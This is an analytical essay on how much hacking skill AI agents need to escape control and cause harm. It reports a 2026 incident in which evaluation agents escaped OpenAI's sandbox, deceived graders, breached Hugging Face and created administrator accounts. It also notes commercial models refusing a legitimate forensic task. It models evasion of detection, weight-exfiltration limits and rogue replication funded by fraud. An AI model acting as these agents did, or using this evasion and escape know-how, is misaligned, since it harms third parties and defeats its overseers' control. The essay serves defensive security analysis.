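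By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. This kind of attack doesn't have to exploit a software flaw in the victim's systems. It can succeed because people or automated programs wrongly trust the package and install it, which makes it closer to deceiving an employee than to breaking a hardened product. The number of affected systems doesn't show how carefully their owners had protected them.

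Google's Gemini also entered three companies, and other cases involved Meta and the Australian Medicare portal. These cases widen the range of organisations involved, but they can't simply be counted as evidence for either view, because entry with a leaked password and entry through a zero-day each count as one intrusion. At Hugging Face, it took detailed forensic reports from both sides to tell which steps needed a new flaw and which needed only a credential that someone had left in public.

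## How much detection and response raise the skill required

OpenAI's agents failed three times to reach the internet through the rebuilt package server before one of them got through on 8 July. The failures had no consequences for the agents. In an actively defended network, someone might have noticed the first failure and shut them out, so they would have needed a much better chance of succeeding on each try.

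### When a failed try can end the attack

In the earlier example of three barriers at Ostrey Pumps, an agent passed each barrier on 5% of its tries and kept its progress. It needed about 60 tries on average and was certain to get through eventually. Suppose each failed try also has a 10% chance of leading Ostrey's security team to evict the agent, permanently removing its access.

Each try then has three possible outcomes. The agent passes the barrier 5% of the time. It fails and the team evicts it 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.10). In the other 85.5% of cases it fails unnoticed and tries again. Only the first two outcomes settle the matter, so the chance of passing the barrier before eviction is

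0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%.

The chance of passing all three barriers is 34% cubed, or about 4%. In general, if a try succeeds with probability *s* and a failed try leads to eviction with probability *e*, the chance of passing one barrier is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*).

| Chance that a failed try leads to eviction | Agent passes one barrier | Agent passes all three | Success rate per try needed for an even chance at all three |
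|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | Anything above zero |
| 1% | 84% | 59% | 4% |
| 5% | 51% | 13% | 16% |
| 10% | 34% | 4% | 28% |
| 25% | 17% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 66% |

The first three columns describe the original agent, which succeeds on 5% of its tries. The last column shows how much better an agent would have to be to have an even chance of getting through. If nobody evicts intruders, any agent with some chance of success gets through in the end. At a 10% eviction rate, an agent needs to succeed on 28% of its tries, more than five times the original rate. A larger computing budget can't make up the difference, because the agent usually loses its access long before it runs out of money.

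In this model, only failures raise an alarm. An agent that logs in with a leaked password on its first try raises no alarm, so detection raises the required skill least when the defender has made that kind of mistake.

The model also assumes that eviction is permanent. If the agent can start again from the outside, it needs about 250 tries on average to pass all three barriers. That is roughly four times as many as in an unwatched network, a small obstacle for an agent that can run in thousands of copies. To keep an evicted agent out, the team has to close the route it used.

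Finally, the model assumes that the team responds as soon as it notices a failure. If the response takes long enough for the agent to make 5 more tries, the chance of passing all three barriers rises from 4% to 6%. With 20 more tries it is 20%, and with 60 more it is 68%. A response time that would be quick against a person may therefore be slow against an agent that makes many more tries per hour.

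### How well agents stay unnoticed

Nobody has published data on how often defenders evict intruders from a real network, so the evidence on detection is indirect. Some of it comes from Irregular, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short tasks in three areas. Sol scored 51% on evasion and Astra scored 52%. Astra improved more on Sol's scores in the other two areas, from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On a separate set of long, multi-stage scenarios, Sol's average success rate was 27% and Astra's was 59%.

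Evasion therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically as a model gets better at breaking in. But the three areas together contain only 22 challenges, so the evasion scores are based on few tasks. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, since it scored 100% in the other two areas. A score of 52% also can't serve directly as an input to the model above, because it doesn't measure how often a real security team would notice the agent or how the team would respond.

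AISI let AI models search for mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live platform. AISI reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and ran sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

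The repeated attempts fit the assumption that an agent is detected through its failures. The skill required also depends heavily on which of the two systems a company uses. A company relying on the basic one would have had an eviction rate of zero in this exercise, however good its security staff. The exercise shows only that some of this activity is detectable, because AISI doesn't report whether the five-step path to other users' data set off an alarm, and nobody was trying to evict the agent.

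Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, provides even less evidence about detection because, as the NCSC's Haigh pointed out, it had no staff to respond. Diario TI reports that he thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. In a passage quoted by Mathur, AISI writes that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any security team. In the model, an attacker avoids detection by lowering the eviction rate and outpaces it by making enough tries before defenders respond.

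GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours. Even in that run, a team that watched Zero Energy around the clock would have had time to intervene if it had recognised the attack early. If the attack began on a Friday evening, a team that worked office hours could have missed all of it.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which added AI defenders to practice networks, provides more direct evidence. The defenders clearly helped, but attackers still succeeded in up to 55% of cases.

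*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reported that capture-the-flag puzzles represent defensive monitoring poorly and that AISI was building ranges with defensive tools to correct this. Defensive software is much easier to add to a range than a security team, which would have to be on duty for every run. Watching GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs one after another would have taken a team roughly 470 hours, if the average run was about as long as the median.

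### Three alerts at OpenAI

The events of June and July 2026 were an unplanned test of detection against real agents. OpenAI's technical report records three alerts about its agents' behaviour, all of which fell on a weekend.

| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
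| Sunday 5 July | An alert followed the package server's crash, and responders found that agents had become its administrators | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None recorded at OpenAI |
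| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data |
| Sunday 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of the package server's identity | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside storage | OpenAI identified its own models as the likely source and began containing them |

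Responders learned from the first alert that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The agents had become administrators of the server only the day before, and they didn't start running their own programs on it until 29 June. OpenAI could have interrupted them at an early stage by stopping the run on 27 June.

This supports the view that detection works when people act on it. Security engineer Horatau calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". OpenAI partly agrees, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board, although the staff who handled the June alert knew it existed.

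Horatau's reading explains the 5 July alert less well. OpenAI did act on it, but agents were on the internet again about a day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI had evicted them from one server without working out why they kept attacking it, and then put new agents in much the same position. Under the model, an attacker evicted in this way only needs some extra tries.

The opposing view is that organisations respond too slowly to intrusions that run at machine speed. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* quotes Rik Ferguson, a vice-president at the security company Forescout, who expects human-speed security operations to struggle. But machine speed doesn't explain OpenAI's first two failures, because a human intruder could also have done a great deal in the time available. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the intrusion at Hugging Face, and another eleven days between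 the agents' return to the internet and the alert on 19 July.

The afternoon of 19 July is better evidence for this view. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage, which included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool itself. Just before 16:00 they broke out of a container and gained full rights on the machine running it, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. At 17:34 agents captured the text that proved they had solved one of the evaluation's tasks. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

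Many companies would probably be satisfied to start responding within six hours on a Sunday. In this case, the agents achieved their goal three minutes before the response began. OpenAI doesn't report that they used the sensor credentials to interfere with its monitoring, but an agent with more reason to hide could have tried.

Cleaning up also took much more work than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' messages. OpenAI then had to rebuild the affected cluster and its storage. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's family, except for one rarely used version that it discovered on 29 July.

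### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face had less warning than OpenAI. Agents read the first files from its production systems early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there that afternoon. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected it "earlier this week", which probably means Monday at the earliest. The agents had already downloaded the 731-megabyte file of test material on Sunday.

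The pace of the intrusion was far beyond what one person could sustain. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 of which took place on the Saturday alone, an average of more than five a minute. At that rate, the agent would have taken almost 1,800 actions in the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to respond on 19 July. Most actions are too small to count as an attempt to get past a barrier, but if even one in thirty did, the delay would have given the agent about 60 extra attempts.

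An agent that takes so many actions should also be easier to notice than a careful person who takes few. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* argues that Elastic's existing detection rules cover several stages of the attack, including a worker that unexpectedly starts running commands. Elastic sells these rules and matched them to the attack after Hugging Face had published the details, so the behaviour was recognisable, but a customer might still not have caught it in time. Elastic also warns that campaigns by agents greatly increase the number of alerts. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity, and a team that receives hundreds of alerts may investigate the wrong ones first.

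An agent could avoid much of this attention by working slowly and trying only what is likely to succeed, but it would then lose most of the advantage of speed and numbers. Active defence is therefore the strongest argument against the view that persistence matters more than skill, as long as someone responds. The July agents didn't have to choose between stealth and speed, because OpenAI's staff noticed them in June and let them continue. Their later success is therefore weak evidence that they could have evaded a team trying to remove them.

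Hugging Face ended the intrusion only after the agents had taken what they came for. It did so by closing the flaws in its dataset processing, replacing the stolen credentials and rebuilding the machines the agents had controlled.

### Automated defence

Defenders can also use AI to respond faster, as Hugging Face has done. A language model sorted through the company's security alerts and brought together the signals that revealed the intrusion. Other AI agents then analysed the attack log in hours, a job that the company says would usually have taken people days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

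Even with the AI sorting, the agents spent a weekend inside the network. Hugging Face's changes after the incident included making sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay was in getting the alert to a person.

OpenAI has expanded a different kind of monitoring, in which automated systems examine an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet for three days by then and often wrote explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the evaluation's automated graders. However, OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident closely, and it doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms. An alert alone wouldn't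 have been enough either, as the events of 27 June showed. Hugging Face couldn't have used this method, because normally only the company running an agent can read its reasoning.

The UK government wants to use automated defence on a national scale. The NCSC's proposed "Cyber Shield" would have some AI agents look for weaknesses and others defend against attacks in real time. Ferguson supports the idea but warns that automated systems without enough context or safeguards may take wrong defensive actions, which in a hospital, for example, can be as disruptive as an attack.

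Automated defence could do such damage through false alarms. Suppose each of Ostrey's 800 employees does 50 things a day that monitoring software checks, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. That produces 40 false alarms a day. If the software only reports them, the security team spends its day checking employees' logins. If it locks accounts by itself, 40 people a day can't work, and Ostrey will soon make it less sensitive, which also lowers the eviction rate for intruders.

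Tripwires avoid some of this problem, and OpenAI is adding them to its research network. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no employee has reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it is suspicious. Agents that try every credential they find, as some did in July, would be especially likely to set one off.

An AI developer can also tolerate more false alarms than a hospital can, because wrongly pausing an evaluation does little harm beyond the delay. Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, this procedure would have stopped the runs by about 13:00, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds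 to an alert.

NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse, responding to the year's incidents, said that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough". If an agent still runs on its developer's machines, the developer can pause it, which is a very strong form of eviction because it stops the agent everywhere it has gained access, including other companies' networks. Pausing doesn't stop programs the agent has left running elsewhere, and it is no use against an agent that has copied its weights to a machine the developer doesn't control.

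## How the agent's starting point and goal change the skill required

The skill an agent needs depends on what it is trying to do and what access it has at the start. An agent can do a lot of harm without copying its weights to an outside machine. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sent commands over the internet while the model ran at OpenAI.

| Goal | What the agent already holds | What stands in its way | Skill that matters most |
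|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a test environment | The ability to run code there, and often a working credential | The sandbox, network controls and the developer's monitoring | Finding a flaw or an oversight in a small boundary |
| Copying its own weights out | The same, but no access to the weights | Protection of the weights, limits on outgoing data, and the need for somewhere to run the copy | Privilege escalation and lateral movement without being noticed |
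| Entering some third party's systems | An internet connection and any credentials it finds in public | The defences of the weakest suitable organisation | Finding ordinary mistakes across many targets |
| Taking control of one chosen piece of critical infrastructure | An internet connection, with no inside access | That operator's defences, and often a separate control network | Whatever hacking skill that operator's defences demand, plus knowledge of its machinery |

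The second goal, stealing the agent's own weights, is difficult because the weights are on the servers that run the model, and the agent's tools usually work on a different machine. An agent that has taken full control of its container still has to break into those servers and then get a very large file out of the company.

Targets for the fourth goal can be critical without being well defended. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. Even then, an agent that gets in may not know how to operate the equipment. Claude Mythos Preview has completed an attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, but an agent attacking a real plant would first have to learn about that plant's layout and safety equipment.

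### Free choice of victim

An intruder who wants Ostrey Pumps' designs has to breach Ostrey, however good its defences are. An intruder who only needs a computer on which to run a program can use any company's. The skill required is then that of the easiest acceptable target:

required skill = min over acceptable targets of (the skill that target requires).

Suppose companies' defences are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. Breaching a typical company takes a skill of 50. The easiest of 20 companies picked at random takes about 5 on average, and the easiest of 1,000 takes about 0.1. The agent also has to find the easiest target, but software can check many companies with little effort.

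RAND's classes of attacker reflect this difference. A capable criminal group counts as OC3 when it pursues a particular target, but as OC2 when its attack is untargeted or a low priority. Experienced hackers who attack completely at random count only as OC1. An attacker is equally skilled either way, but a company needs less protection against one who will move on to an easier victim.

Many targets are easy to breach. RAND describes an attack in which hackers held nearly 23,000 databases to ransom after a common misconfiguration had left them open without a password. It also reported in 2024 that automated scans found known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40% of websites, though many of those issues would not let an intruder in.

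The July intrusion shows the same difference within one operation. The agents could use almost any provider for their base and storage, so they could rely on other people's carelessness. They had no such choice with OpenAI and Hugging Face, where they needed zero-days.

An agent trying to run its own weights has fewer potential victims. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Far fewer organisations have that much equipment than have an ordinary server, and those that do have good reason to monitor its use.

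### An agent already inside the company

An agent working inside an AI company can skip many of the 38 attack methods RAND lists. It doesn't have to deceive an employee, crack a password or exploit unpatched software to get in, because the company has given it credentials and lets it run code. It even starts ahead of most states in one respect, because the company itself brought it inside. RAND estimates that attackers up to OC3 have at most a 20% chance of placing a recruit among a company's staff, and that only OC5 attackers have more than an 80% chance.

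The agent still has to expand its access. RAND's experts thought a team of experienced professionals would very probably manage this at a company with only basic protection. The agent's other options include exploiting misconfigurations, finding a less secure copy of the weights, and exploiting flaws in the software that runs AI models, which RAND considers less secure than most software.

The agent can use physical attacks and bribery only if it can pay or persuade people to help. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal who they are or what they want, and that capable attackers can hire local criminals anonymously. To prevent such attacks, a developer therefore has to control the agent's messages and payments as well as its access to computers.

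SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as an insider in their SL5 draft. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply ideas from staff vetting and supervision to AI systems. They argue that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness, and that outsiders may turn them against their employers. A state could then supply the plan while the agent supplies the access, so together they might need less hacking skill than either would alone.

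Some defences against human insiders work less well against an AI agent. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, on the assumption that a dishonest employee will struggle to find an accomplice. If a company lets one copy of a model write the code and another approve it, both may have the same fault. The July agents also cooperated readily through their message board. The rule works much better if at least one reviewer is a person who understands the change.

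RAND's SL3 also limits how many people may have each kind of access: 100 may run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights. These limits do little to restrict access if one employee's account can start a thousand agents.

Another weakness, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an attacker could get data out by combining operations that are each authorised, and the protections built into current AI chips don't prevent this. One remedy they suggest is a research design in which the chip checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. Another is to run only fixed programs that the company has verified, both singly and in combination. Without such checks, an agent might not need a software flaw, only the ability to work out a useful combination of operations, as some models did on AISI's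 own platform.

Developers can test their defenses against an attacker that starts inside the system. At SL3, RAND recommends having an outside team attack the system with an employee's credentials. Nevo wants US agencies to run similar exercises every quarter on strategically important AI systems. At SL4, RAND adds software that sits beside the weights and constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. This resembles an escape attempt, but simple software tries only the routes its programmers thought of. Using a current AI model instead would make the test both harder and riskier.

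### Barriers that hacking skill does not remove directly

Some barriers don't depend on software being free of flaws. At SL4, for example, a change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see and block it. An agent can write a malicious change in seconds, but it can't shorten the wait unless it gets around the rule.

Physical isolation is a stronger barrier of this kind. RAND cites a study covering 15 years and 17 malicious programs built to reach isolated networks. All of them relied on USB devices, and researchers suspected state involvement in every case. An agent whose model runs inside the isolated network doesn't have to break in, but to get its data out it still needs a person to carry it or an unintended link to the outside.

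One of RAND's experts said that automated tests of secret and top-secret networks found unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. RAND also describes attackers who disrupt an important service so that staff hurrying to repair it connect outside equipment to the isolated network. An agent that helps to run the service could easily cause such a fault. At SL5, RAND would forbid connecting outside equipment even if the service stays down.

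A cap on outgoing data can be much stricter than the one megabyte per second in the earlier example. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the building, copying out a model's two terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) of weights takes 2,000 / 10 = 200 days.

This calculation assumes the cap holds and covers every way out. If software enforces the cap, an agent that gains administrator access may be able to raise it, and hacking skill matters again. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the cap at SL4, for instance through cables that can't carry more. It suggests limiting outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, which is 100 gigabytes for this model.

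But the agent may not need all 2,000 gigabytes. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is shortened to 4 bits, and that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The times below assume that the original uses 16 bits for each weight.

| What the agent copies | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Time at 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 20 years |
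| All weights, shortened to 4 bits | 500 GB | 50 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the shortened weights | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 15 months |

RAND advises developers to set the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. For this model, a 5% cap would then allow 10 gigabytes a year, and even the smallest copy in the table would take more than 12 years to transfer.

A long transfer also gives the developer more time to notice it. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone notices, the agent has about a 13% chance of finishing a 200-day transfer undetected, but an 88% chance of finishing a 12.5-day one.

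RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. How much a cap disrupts legitimate work depends on what the system is for. A cap of ten gigabytes a day allows well over a billion words of plain text, which is probably plenty for a research site. A cap of a hundred gigabytes a year allows only about 45 million words a day, and a popular chatbot could easily send its users more than that.

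The cap is little help against the other three goals. An agent that attacks another company from its developer's machines mainly sends commands, which use very little data. A 731-megabyte file, the size of the one the July agents took from Hugging Face, would pass through the 10-gigabyte cap in less than two hours.

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and that strong containment could only provide time to find better solutions. She gave no detailed argument. A model's intelligence doesn't increase the amount of data a cable can carry, but a sufficiently capable agent might persuade or deceive the people who install the cable, approve exceptions and repair faults. Her claim is therefore more plausible for a facility where many people work and often make changes than for one that hardly ever changes.

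### Running and spreading after an escape

An agent that gets its weights out still needs chips to run them on, money to pay for the chips and a way to avoid being shut down. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested these abilities separately, using 86 tasks in 20 families across four areas: obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models AISI tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families even on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud machines and copy model weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many providers require and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on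 their own.

Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous measure for an agent on the run, which may not get ten attempts if it loses its account or money when it fails. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% chance of at least one success in ten has only about a 7% chance on each attempt.

Models then improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave success rates on its self-replication tests of about 5% for models from 2023 and about 60% for the best models of 2025. AISI still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. The July agents later got a base and storage for free, which showed that part of self-replication is possible outside a test. But running a few programs takes far less computing power than running a frontier model.

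In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to a capable AI agent copying itself on a large scale once it is outside its developer's control. A model could get out through theft, open release or its own escape. Its copies would then make money, for example through email fraud against businesses, and use it to obtain chips for more copies. METR estimated that 5% of the existing market for that kind of fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The copies could get around identity checks by using shell companies or buying gaming chips in shops, and could spread themselves over many hidden groups of machines.

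One reply is that the authorities could stop the copies from multiplying without finding every hidden machine. If the copies earn enough to increase their number by 20% a month, the authorities can stop the growth by shutting down one in six each month, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. They might manage that even if finding every copy was impractical. Fraudsters also face competition and banks that adapt, so an income that pays for growth at first may not last.

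METR did not make the threat a priority. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the post, reports that METR chose to focus on testing general autonomy and the ability to adapt rather than develop a specific threshold for the threat. That choice makes sense if an agent needs those abilities for every step, but it doesn't make any step harder.

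For a model whose weights anyone can download, the first step takes no hacking. Someone only has to start the model and let it run on its own, and the remaining work is mostly committing fraud, passing identity checks and keeping machines running. Elite hacking skill matters much more for a closed model, because an agent or a thief must first get the weights past the developer's defences.

An agent could also avoid moving its weights by running extra copies of itself on its developer's own chips without permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards agents for solving a problem by any means available.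 A limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the weights never leave, and the agent doesn't have to pass an outside provider's identity check. The developer can still find the extra copies by checking what its chips are running, and switch them off.
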